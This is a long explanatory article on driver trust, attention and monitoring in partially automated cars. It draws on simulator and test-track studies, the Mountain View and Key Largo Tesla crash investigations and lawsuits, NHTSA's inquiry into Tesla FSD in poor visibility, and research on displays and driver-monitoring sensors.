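In 2019, Kraus and colleagues published two simulator experiments that tracked how trust changed. In one, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while their car drove itself along a motorway. They rated their trust on a seven-point scale after each of seven overtaking maneuvers.

Nothing went wrong for 15 of the participants, and their average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. For the other 16, the car malfunctioned about halfway through, went into a safe mode, and slowed to a stop at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then rose to 5.74 after one trouble-free overtaking maneuver. By the end of the series, the two groups' trust did not differ by more than chance could explain.

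Takeover requests also lowered trust, even though a car that hands back control when it reaches the limits of its abilities is working as intended. Trust recovered after the first request but not after a second near the end of the drive, though participants had little time left to regain it.

The other experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an explanation in advance would prevent the dip in trust. Some participants learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and they experienced a malfunction during practice. When the car later malfunctioned, their trust fell only from 5.75 to 5.67. Among people without this preparation, it fell from 5.60 to 5.13 before recovering. Hearing about the car's weaknesses did not significantly lower initial trust, but with 11 to 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

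The quick recovery was understandable because the car had dealt with its own malfunction by stopping safely, which gave participants some reason to conclude that its failures were harmless. Applying that conclusion to a partially automated car would be dangerous, because such a car may fail without any signal and keep moving.

### What reliability does to attention

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, varied the reliability of a simulated self-driving car. They put 30 people, nearly all students, in a simulator with its steering wheel and pedals covered. The car drove along a foggy street for about a minute while the participant played a word game. Near an intersection, a display showed whether the car had detected anything and suggested braking or driving on, and the participant had seven seconds to choose which to do. Each participant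 did this 16 times, and the car was right in all, three-quarters or half of the trials, depending on the group.

| Car's suggestions correct | Trust (1–5) | Self-rated awareness (1–5) | Suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 | 100% |
| 75% | 3.40 | 3.05 | 76% |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.26 | 52% |

As reliability went up, trust went up and awareness of the situation went down. One participant with the perfect car said she had practically stopped looking at the surroundings by the last few drives. Li and colleagues had not expected awareness to fall as trust rose, because two earlier studies had found that the two rose together.

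The result fits the irony that Bainbridge described, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The group with the perfect car never met an error, so the result doesn't show whether they would have missed one. The awareness questionnaire also asked how complex and changeable the situation was and how much concentration it demanded. People who had to double-check an unreliable car may have scored higher because their job was harder, even if they were no more aware of the road.

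The last column of the table is more encouraging. People followed the car's suggestions almost exactly as often as the suggestions were right, and 98% of all drives ended with the correct action, so they must have accepted nearly all the good advice and rejected nearly all the bad. They hardly overrelied on the car. But they had a plain view of the pedestrian and seven seconds to respond to a display that prompted them to decide, whereas a driver on a motorway gets no prompt.

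### After a month on real roads

The best evidence that drivers' attention drifts outside the laboratory comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. IIHS lent cars to volunteers and recorded what they did. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes those who drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car centered in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Adaptive cruise control, which leaves the steering to the driver, had a smaller effect.

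A larger set of Volvo data followed in 2024, covering three groups of drivers over four weeks. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, the third group, unlike the drivers in the 2020 study, was about as distracted in the first two weeks as in the last two, and spent more than 30% of their time with the system on doing something else. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* suggests that these people may have driven a great deal in conditions where the system performs well. If so, its good performance may have reduced their attention within days rather than weeks.

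In a companion study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to Fast Company Middle East, they covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. That is about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel.

These volunteers chose when to switch the automation on. They probably used it on easier roads, where they might have looked away more even while driving manually, so the system may not account for the whole factor of 12 between automated and manual driving. Road choice explains the change over the first month less well, though drivers may also have started using the system in different places. Ian Reagan, who led the Volvo research, couldn't say whether changes to the car's software explained the differences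 between the groups, but noted that all three were more distracted with the technology. These results don't show how often a distracted volunteer would have missed a failure.

### Watching the road and crashing anyway

A driver can watch the road while still waiting for the car to act. Victor and colleagues tested this on a track with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Each driver supervised a car that performed almost flawlessly for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. Then the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, neither of which the automation would avoid.

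*How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation (Ljung Aust, 2020), reports that reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes forward and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Victor and colleagues conclude that engagement partly means understanding that one has to act, which neither watching the road nor holding the wheel guarantees. In terms of the formula above, a driver can miss a failure that he is looking at. The 28% combines collisions with cars and collisions with garbage bags, so it should not be read as a crash rate for ordinary roads. Some drivers may have thought a bag wasn't worth swerving for, and everyone knew they were on a test track. Still, half an hour of good driving by the car was enough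 to produce the effect, and telling people the truth about the system did not remove it.

### How long does a takeover need?

In conditional automation, the driver may be allowed to read while the car drives, so a takeover request has to leave enough time to resume control. The time depends on the reason for the request. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, a simulator experiment from the early 2020s, drivers had 45 seconds when the car was approaching the end of the road section it could handle. When something unexpected happened, such as the loss of a sensor, they had 8 seconds and a more urgent alarm. At 108 km/h, a car covers 1,350 meters in 45 seconds and 240 meters in 8.

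The experimenters chose those budgets rather than measuring the shortest safe takeover time, which varies with the road and traffic. A driver may have his hands on the wheel in a few seconds and still not know what is in the next lane. That hardly matters on a straight, empty road, but it may matter a great deal if he has to change lanes around a broken-down lorry, and grabbing the wheel quickly could then be worse than taking it slowly. An experiment that stops the clock when the driver touches the controls will therefore underestimate the time he needs in heavy traffic.

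Drivers of partially automated cars may get no request to take over. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that drivers need time to regain awareness, and a sudden failure may not give them enough. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020) grades silent failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. That time differs greatly between a gentle drift on a straight road and losing the lane in a bend.

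In the 2023 simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a partially automated car that reached its limits in a bend, and all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took longer to steer because they first had to put them back. The car also braked hard for no reason during the study. Drivers could override the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 did not manage it, even though half the participants had received the kind of information found in a car's manual.

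All 32 people failed, so their individual attitudes to the car can't be the whole explanation. Some of the car's failures may leave too little time to react, even for a driver with well-calibrated trust, and the study concludes that courts should reconsider what they expect of the driver.

### Mountain View, 2018

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla sport utility vehicle with Autopilot engaged hit a crash attenuator, a cushion in front of a highway barrier, in Mountain View, California. The driver, surnamed Huang, died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its report, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, in 2020.

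The car did not warn Huang as it headed toward the barrier. The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says* quotes the NTSB as saying that the car's collision avoidance systems "were not designed to, and did not, detect the crash attenuator". The car also monitored his attention by measuring the turning force he applied to the steering wheel, and investigators found that this check was ineffective and contributed to the crash.

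Huang took no evasive action, and the car had not detected his hands on the wheel. CollisionWeek's *NTSB says Tesla crash investigation demonstrates limitations todays ADAS systems* (2020) reports the NTSB's view that this is consistent with distraction by a portable device. The agency thought he had probably been playing a game on his phone and had relied too much on Autopilot. It could observe the reliance more or less directly in the car's data, but what he believed about the car can only be inferred, since nobody could ask him.

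Other factors besides overtrust contributed to Huang's death. The car could not warn him, and state transportation officials had not repaired the attenuator, or crash cushion, after an earlier collision damaged it. The NTSB found that Huang would probably have survived if they had.

### Key Largo, 2019

George McGee survived his crash and testified about what he had expected from his car. The fullest public record is a 2025 pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*, which separates agreed facts from disputed ones.

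On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph there, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. Just over a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it, but the car kept steering.

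Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign, which he later agreed he could have seen from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at that speed. The car ran through the intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The car's sensors had picked up the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. According to the manual, the forward collision warning monitored up to 525 feet ahead, a distance McGee's car covered in just under 6 seconds. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 150 feet away and its driver was looking at the floor.

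It is less clear whether the emergency braking should have worked. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched it off, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that it should have triggered. A system can also detect an object without correctly judging that the car will hit it.

McGee testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at signs and lights, and that watching for them was his job. But according to the plaintiffs, he also believed that it would help him avoid collisions, and that "if there was a parked car, it would stop and not hit it". His trust had some of what Lee and See call functional specificity, because he trusted the car to avoid obstacles but not to stop at signs. On that road, the obstacle came right after the stop sign.

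His record with the car fits the pattern in the IIHS studies. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He frequently responded to them by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive to restart the system, and carrying on with Autopilot. On the final trip he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

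The plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings attributed the crash to complacency and confusion about what Autopilot could do. But she conceded she could not know whether McGee would have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot. Drivers without Autopilot also run that stop sign. The parties agreed that McGee could have avoided the collision or made it less severe by doing what the driver of a Level 2 car must do.

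In August 2025, a jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, 2025). Tesla's share came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

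Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that McGee "overrode every safety feature" and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs had said the car should have refused to run Autopilot on that road, watched its driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. The brief replies that braking for more kinds of hazard would also cause more braking for hazards that aren't there. This is a real drawback, as the participants who could not override the phantom braking found. But the claim that McGee "overrode every safety feature" goes further than the pre-trial record, in which both sides accepted that Autopilot was still partly engaged and disagreed about the emergency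 brake.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs told the appeals court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla argued that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

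### What crash records leave out

Similar crashes have continued in Teslas and other cars. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using partial automation hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened nearly 50 special investigations between 2016 and June 2026 into Tesla crashes that may have involved driver assistance and that killed about two dozen people in total.

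Two dozen deaths, with the same count of investigations, could come from a system that makes driving much safer or much more dangerous, depending on how many miles people drove with it on. Suppose, for illustration, that similar drivers on the same roads without the system had 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles. If people had driven 10 billion miles with the system on, the rate would be 0.24, less than half the rate without it. If they had driven only 2 billion miles, the rate would be 1.2, twice the rate without it.

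A fair comparison group is as hard to find as the mileage. Tesla's manual for McGee's car said that drivers should use its automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, where driving is generally safer per mile. Comparing those miles with all other driving would make the system look safer than it is. The same objection applies to Tesla's published claim that its cars are far safer with Autopilot than without. A fair comparison would match the roads, the weather, the drivers and the cars' other safety equipment. It would also account for crashes that the system prevented, even though these leave no wreck to investigate.

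Even a single crash can be hard to classify. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists both alcohol impairment and the limits of the car's driver monitoring among the issues in one of the Ford crashes, in Philadelphia. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver said the assistance system had been engaged. A Tesla executive said the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Both statements could be true, as similar accounts partly were in the Key Largo crash.

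Investigators need data from the car to answer this question, but NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* states that no rule requires manufacturers to record how an automated driving system was operating. NTSB investigations also found that manufacturers did not always know about crashes involving their own systems.

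## What should a car tell its driver about its own limits?

A car that nearly always drives well gives its driver few chances to learn where it drives badly. Displays, sounds and explanations can supply some of the missing evidence. Each should correct a particular mistaken belief, but can also encourage a new one.

| Information | Mistaken belief it should correct | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
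| Mode: which functions are on | "The car is steering" (when it has stopped) | "On" looks like "working well" |
| Detection: what the car has found | "It has seen that lorry" | Nothing marks what it has missed |
| Confidence: how likely it is to cope | "It drives equally well everywhere" | Confidence can be high when the car is wrong |
| Intention: what it will do next | "It is about to brake" | A neat planned path can rest on a faulty picture of the road |
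| Reason: why it acted | "It braked for nothing" | A plausible reason can be false |
| Limits: conditions it can't handle | "It wouldn't run here if it couldn't cope" | No warning looks like permission |

### On, but not working properly

Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars*, reviewed the displays of partially automated cars then on sale. Most showed a colored steering-wheel symbol when the automatic steering was on and had found the lane markings. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, the symbol turned from green to grey if the steering was on but not working properly. Drivers have to watch the road, so they will notice that change only by chance. Some cars made no sound when they stopped steering, so the driver's first warning could be the car drifting toward the line.

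Carsten and Martens expect most people to assume that a system works well whenever it is on, and that it will warn them if it doesn't. Displaying the SAE level would not correct these assumptions, because the levels are too coarse. A driver wants to know whether the car is controlling its speed, whether it is keeping its lane and whether it can handle a roundabout. These functions can also stop separately, as they did before the Key Largo crash.

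By 2018, Tesla's display showed lane markings and surrounding vehicles. Carsten and Martens thought this was better at building trust than at preparing a driver to intervene. To use the display as a safety check, the driver has to look down, compare it with the road and notice that something is missing. They considered such a display more suitable for Levels 3 and 4, where the driver has time to study it. A car can also detect something and still fail to brake, as the Key Largo crash showed.

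Augmented reality draws marks on the windscreen over the objects the driver sees, so the driver doesn't need to look down. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, including an earlier experiment in which coloring everything the car had recognized improved people's awareness of the situation without changing their trust or mental effort. This is promising because an uncolored lorry would stand out as one the car had missed, although bright marks on other objects might draw the driver's eye away from it.

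According to *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), drivers in complex city traffic switched the automation off less often when they could see what the car had perceived, and they responded to takeover requests just as quickly. Fewer interventions are an improvement if the drivers had been intervening unnecessarily, but would be a sign of overreliance if some of those interventions were needed.

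### Two experiments on showing uncertainty

Two simulator experiments from 2013 showed that a car can usefully display uncertainty about its own abilities. In one, Helldin and colleagues had 59 Swedish drivers supervise an automated car in snow. One group saw bars showing how well the car could drive itself at that moment. These drivers took control faster when they needed to, and reported less trust in the car, than the group without the bars.

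Beller and colleagues gave participants other tasks to do while a highly automated car drove with varying reliability. Some participants saw a simple human-like symbol when the car was uncertain. When the automation failed, these participants had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes. They also understood the situation and the car's fallibility better, yet they reported more trust.

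Takeovers improved in both experiments, but trust rose with Beller's symbol and fell with Helldin's bars. A manufacturer that judged the displays by trust scores would have kept the symbol and dropped the bars. But bars that stay low through a snowstorm should lower people's trust in the car. A symbol that appears only occasionally may reassure them the rest of the time, and rightly so if it is accurate. This explanation for the difference in trust is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their traffic, tasks and questionnaires.

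Helldin's drivers also spent more time looking away from the road when they had the bars, even though they said they trusted the car less. They seem to have relied on the display to show them when to look up. That could work well in conditional automation, which allows drivers to do other things. In partial automation, where drivers must keep watching the road, they would be relying too much on the display instead of on the car.

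Reading a gauge also takes effort. In 2019 Kunze and colleagues displayed uncertainty as a stylized heartbeat with a number beside it. Drivers adjusted how often they looked at the road to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely, but their workload rose and they did worse at their other task. Peripheral displays, such as a strip of light along the dashboard or a vibrating seat, are meant to reduce this effort because a driver can notice them without looking directly at them, but they can convey only coarse messages. Color suits such messages, and hue was particularly effective at conveying urgency in an augmented-reality study that Colley and colleagues cite.

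### When the confidence information is wrong

In a simulator, the experimenters decide when the car will fail, so they can lower the displayed confidence beforehand. A confidence display in a real car will be less accurate. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (2026), Lee and Pitts had twenty people supervise a simulated car whose confidence display was accurate on some occasions and not on others. Participants made more correct takeover decisions, and trusted the car more, when the displayed confidence matched the car's reliability.

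In this experiment, trust and decision quality improved together, as they should when trust is well calibrated and the display is reliable. But with only 20 participants, the experiment is a poor guide to how inaccurate a display can be before drivers would be better off without it. That threshold matters more to a manufacturer than the finding that accurate information is better than inaccurate information.

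An earlier experiment suggests one way the harm arises. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* (2016), 34 drivers received notices that the car's confidence had fallen, and the car sometimes drifted out of its lane. Drivers were least likely to take over before a drift began when the notices poorly matched the car's performance and the cause of the drift was hard to see. Some drivers in that situation also responded later. Fewer drivers were late when the notices perfectly matched the need to take over. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect, in which people learn to disregard a warning that is often false.

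The participants still rated the notices as useful and acceptable in every condition. A company that only asked its customers whether they liked the feature would not have learned that the badly matched version made some of them slower.

Confidence information may not help even when people have time to consider it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Seeing how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although seeing more of the reasoning behind the advice made them more accurate at deciding when to use it. However, graded warnings had helped in some earlier studies, where people had another task to do at the same time. The researchers suggest that busy people depend more on a confidence signal because they have less time to check the advice themselves.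 A driver who has to act within seconds would probably depend on it more for the same reason.

### Why a car may not know that it is wrong

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. When the software reports 99% confidence, for example, it should be right 99% of the time. Calibration is harder than it sounds, because a score can be correct on average but badly wrong in the conditions that matter.

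Suppose a car reports 99% confidence at 10,000 moments. It is right in 9,850 of the 9,900 moments that occur in clear weather, and in only 50 of the 100 that occur in strong glare. Overall it is right 99% of the time, so the score would look perfectly calibrated in a test that mixed the two conditions. But in glare, the driver would see "99%" while the car was wrong half the time.

Engineers can test glare separately once they know it is a problem, but they can't list every unusual scene in advance. The software learns from examples, which may include few or none like the scene in front of the car. Most such cars interpret camera images with a neural network, a kind of program that can give a confident answer about a picture quite unlike anything in its training data.

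A missed object is worse still. The software can assign low confidence to a blurred shape that might be a lorry, but if it detects no shape at all, it may assign high confidence to the road being empty.

Even a correct score may not help the driver much if it only gives the probability that a shape is a lorry. He needs the probability that the car will cope with the next ten seconds, which also depends on what the lorry does, how the car plans to respond and whether the tires grip. Carsten and Martens doubted the value of a proposed "health bar" partly for this reason. They pointed out that a display describes the present and does not predict that the car will fail a moment later, and that cars often indicated that they had detected the lane markings and still drove out of the lane.

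One partial remedy is to check the cameras against an independent sensor. If radar detects a solid object where the cameras show empty road, the disagreement signals a possible error, even though the car may be unable to determine which sensor is right. Another partial remedy is software that measures the quality of the camera image separately from identifying what the image contains.

### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

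Tesla chose software of the second kind. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is partial automation despite its name. In mid-2021 the company began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognize when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed this stage of the investigation in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system either did not detect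 common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed other crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Even if it had prevented all three, it would apparently have made no difference in the other six.

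NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3,203,754. As Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains, an engineering analysis means the agency thinks a safety problem may be real and significant. It can still end with no finding of a defect, or lead to a recall.

Investigators have since shifted their attention from the cameras toward the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2 letter to Tesla, says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A silent yellow message, like the grey steering wheels of 2018, is easy for a driver to miss while watching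 the road.

The change could have been justified if the alert often appeared when the cameras were working well enough, because drivers would have learned to ignore a loud version, as they did the badly matched notices in 2016. Nobody can judge this without knowing how often the alert was right, was false or failed to appear. NHTSA has asked Tesla for those counts and for the thresholds that trigger the system. It has also asked whether attempts to reduce false braking in poor visibility caused the cars to miss more real hazards.

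The letter also asks how well owners understand what FSD can do in poor visibility, and lists 15 public statements for Tesla to justify or correct. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD's difficulties with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who has read that has some reason to take a yellow message on the screen less seriously.

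Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the 24 requests, including those about driver alerts and false alarms. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as continuing in October, and by early December it had not led to a recall or been closed.

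NHTSA suspects there were more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented a uniform search for crashes. The agency has also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Nobody can be sure an earlier alert would have saved the pedestrian.

A driver who is supervising properly still needs a warning about fog, because he can see the fog but not what it does to the cameras. If the car drives into it without slowing or warning him, his trust in the car may rise just when it should fall.

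### What the car will do next, and why

Many unpleasant surprises come from drivers misjudging what the car is about to do. Carsten and Martens give the example of a car that follows slower traffic along a motorway and then takes an exit. With no vehicle in front, the car accelerates toward its set speed just before a curve. The car is working as designed, but a driver who thinks it has detected the curve will be surprised.

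Showing the car's planned path on the windscreen could help, because the driver can check it against what he sees. If the line runs toward a barrier, he can see that it is wrong without knowing anything about the sensors. Intention displays like this therefore rely less than confidence displays on the car's ability to detect its own weaknesses. They still work only if the driver is looking, and they give him only as much notice as the plan extends ahead.

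The evidence so far is mostly about how such displays make people feel. In an earlier experiment that Colley and colleagues describe, showing the car's own path increased trust, and showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring calibration. It found that drivers' trust followed the risk of the situation only when a panel showed both what the car perceived and what it predicted. This may be because a picture of current traffic does not show which vehicle is about to become a problem.

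Reasons can also help, if they refer to something on the road. In a 2015 simulator study by Koo and colleagues, a car gave spoken messages just before it braked automatically. Messages that only described the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Messages that gave only the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving, and drivers liked them best. Messages that gave both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

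"Obstacle ahead" works partly because the driver can look up and check whether there is an obstacle. An explanation the driver can't check, such as "Adjusting speed for conditions", may make whatever the car does sound sensible. A fair test would give the same explanations in a good car and a bad one. If trust rises equally in both, the explanations are reassuring people without informing them. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (2023) examined reliability and transparency together in conditional automation. It is a good sign when drivers trust a more reliable agent more, but trust gained through transparency is good only if the information helps drivers recognize the agent's mistakes.

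Colley and colleagues' experiment shows how easily a designer can end up with a display that reassures. Over three days, 74 people rated the displays of a simulated Level 4 car online. In some groups, software used the ratings to adjust 16 features, such as the size and transparency of the car's planned path, to find the combination that scored best on measures including trust, perceived safety, mental effort and appearance. Ratings improved for people whose displays the software kept adjusting. But the software had no information about whether the car had perceived the road correctly. If the car had made mistakes, the same method could have found the most comforting way to present them. That danger is limited for passengers who never have to take over, but much greater for a driver who is supposed to be supervising. The researchers discuss the shortcomings of optimizing for subjective ratings.

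### How much can a driver read at speed?

At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 meters a second. A driver who reads four words a second, a fairly typical speed, needs three seconds to read a 12-word message, and the car covers 90 meters in that time. NHTSA's voluntary 2013 guidelines on distraction recommend that drivers never need to look at a built-in device for more than two seconds at a time. Reading about eight words would take the full two seconds, leaving no time to find the message, think about it or look for the hazard.

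Carsten and Martens therefore want displays that drivers can respond to automatically, without having to think. A driver should be able to tell at a glance which functions are on, and a sound should accompany any loss of automation, even if the driver's hands are already on the wheel. Colley and colleagues cite evidence that a symbol with a few words on a head-up display was enough to convey critical information, such as animals crossing.

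A full explanation has to come at another time. It could come after the drive, but in another study they cite, explanations in a smartphone app did not improve the user experience beyond what lights and windscreen displays had achieved. That study measured how people felt about the car, so an app might still teach them about the car's limits. The remaining option is to teach drivers before they set off.

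### Teaching drivers in advance

Written instructions have not worked well. Drivers in Beggiato's study forgot limits they had read about but not encountered on the road, and some drivers in Victor's test-track study crashed despite explicit warnings.

Practice may do more than a warning alone, because it ties the warning to an experience. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that a malfunction barely lowered trust among drivers who had been prepared in this way for trouble with large white surfaces. The paper counts this as a benefit of openness, and it does mean that people will not reject a useful car over a fault they had expected. But the result does not show whether the training would also help someone notice a white truck that the car had missed, because steady trust after a failure could reflect a better understanding of the car or just less alarm.

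*From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) measured both trust and behavior. Twenty-six students practiced for five minutes in a simulator with conditional automation, including one takeover, and then responded to four more takeover requests while searching for targets on a tablet. Those who trusted the car more found more targets and were not clearly slower to respond, though the researchers warn that the experiment could have missed a modest delay. It also had no group without practice, so we can't tell whether practice kept the trusting drivers quick. Everyone knew takeover requests were coming and had been told to respond as fast as possible. For each takeover, the researchers measured only how quickly drivers first touched a control, not how well they then drove.

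Experts want more information from the car too. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in a car on real roads while a person imitated a Level 3 system for traffic jams. Thinking aloud, the assessors repeatedly said that the system needed to be transparent and predictable. The study was meant to help licensing bodies decide how to assess people who use such systems. A test could include a failure that the car does not announce, which would reveal more than asking a candidate to recite the system's limits.

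### Do the design principles hold up?

Carsten and Martens proposed six principles for how a car should communicate with its driver. It should make its abilities and status clear, encourage calibrated trust, keep the driver's attention at the right level, minimize surprises, provide comfort by reducing uncertainty and stress, and be easy to use. They reasoned from earlier research and displays on the market, and later evidence supports some of the principles better than others.

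Their argument for making the car's status clear has held up well. The silent grey symbol they criticized in 2018 closely resembles the silent yellow alert that NHTSA is asking about in 2026. The experiments also support their emphasis on timing, since drivers made better use of warnings that came when they needed to act.

Calibrated trust and comfort are harder to combine. Displaying doubt adds uncertainty, and an honest display will sometimes cause stress. The safest messages in Koo's study were unpopular, and Kunze's heartbeat display raised workload. The six principles don't rank comfort against calibration, but Carsten and Martens put the combined safety of car and driver above every other goal, and they consider overtrust more dangerous than undertrust. By that standard, a partially automated car should display its doubt when its cameras are working poorly, even if this makes the driver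 somewhat less comfortable.

Information that improves takeovers can also make drivers supervise the car less closely. Helldin's drivers looked away more when they had a good display. If a car requires constant watching, its confidence gauge should therefore also be tested in cases where the car fails while the gauge is still high. Experiments in which the gauge is always right don't include such cases.

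Carsten and Martens also recommend that if a system is unsafe on certain roads or above certain speeds, the car should recognize those conditions and refuse to switch the system on. This doesn't depend on the driver reading anything. Designers can do this now for conditions that a map or speedometer identifies reliably, such as an intersection. Fog and glare are harder for a camera-only car, because it has to detect them with the same cameras they impair. If it can't detect them in time, the driver still has to notice the danger.

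## Can a car make sure that its driver is paying attention?

A driver can notice what his car has missed only if he is awake, watching the road and ready to act. Driver monitoring uses sensors and software to estimate whether he is. No sensor measures attention itself, but a car can detect the usual signs of it, such as a hand on the wheel or a face turned toward the windscreen, and warn the driver when they are missing. However, a driver can show these signs without supervising the car.

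### Hands on the wheel

The cheapest method uses a torque sensor, which measures turning force in the steering. Cars with electric power steering already have one, so the manufacturer mainly has to add software. If the sensor registers no force from the driver for some time, the car reminds him to hold the wheel.

With this method, an attentive driver who rests his hands lightly on the wheel may get a reminder he doesn't need. The method can also miss an inattentive driver. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, points out that a resting arm or a slumped body can apply enough force to prevent the reminder. Some owners attach devices to the wheel to get the same effect.

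A touch sensor uses electrodes in the steering wheel's rim to detect a hand by its effect on an electric field. A light grip is enough, so attentive drivers get fewer needless reminders. But a driver can keep one hand on the wheel and hold a phone in the other indefinitely without triggering a reminder.

### Eyes on the road

A cabin camera films the driver's face, usually under infrared light so that it also works at night. Software locates the head and eyes, estimates where the driver is looking, and can measure how long the eyelids stay closed. This is the only one of these methods that can detect a driver who is reading a phone with a hand on the wheel.

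The camera needs a clear view, however. Camera monitoring will not activate if something covers the lens, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to Tesla's owner's manual as reported by Digital Trends. The car then goes back to checking for force on the wheel, according to Electrek. In July 2026 someone filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep, at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway with two children in the car.

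| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Touch sensor | Cabin camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road, hands off the wheel | Warns | Warns | Passes |
| Watching the road, light grip | May warn | Passes | Passes |
| Reading a phone, one hand on the wheel | May pass | Passes | Warns |
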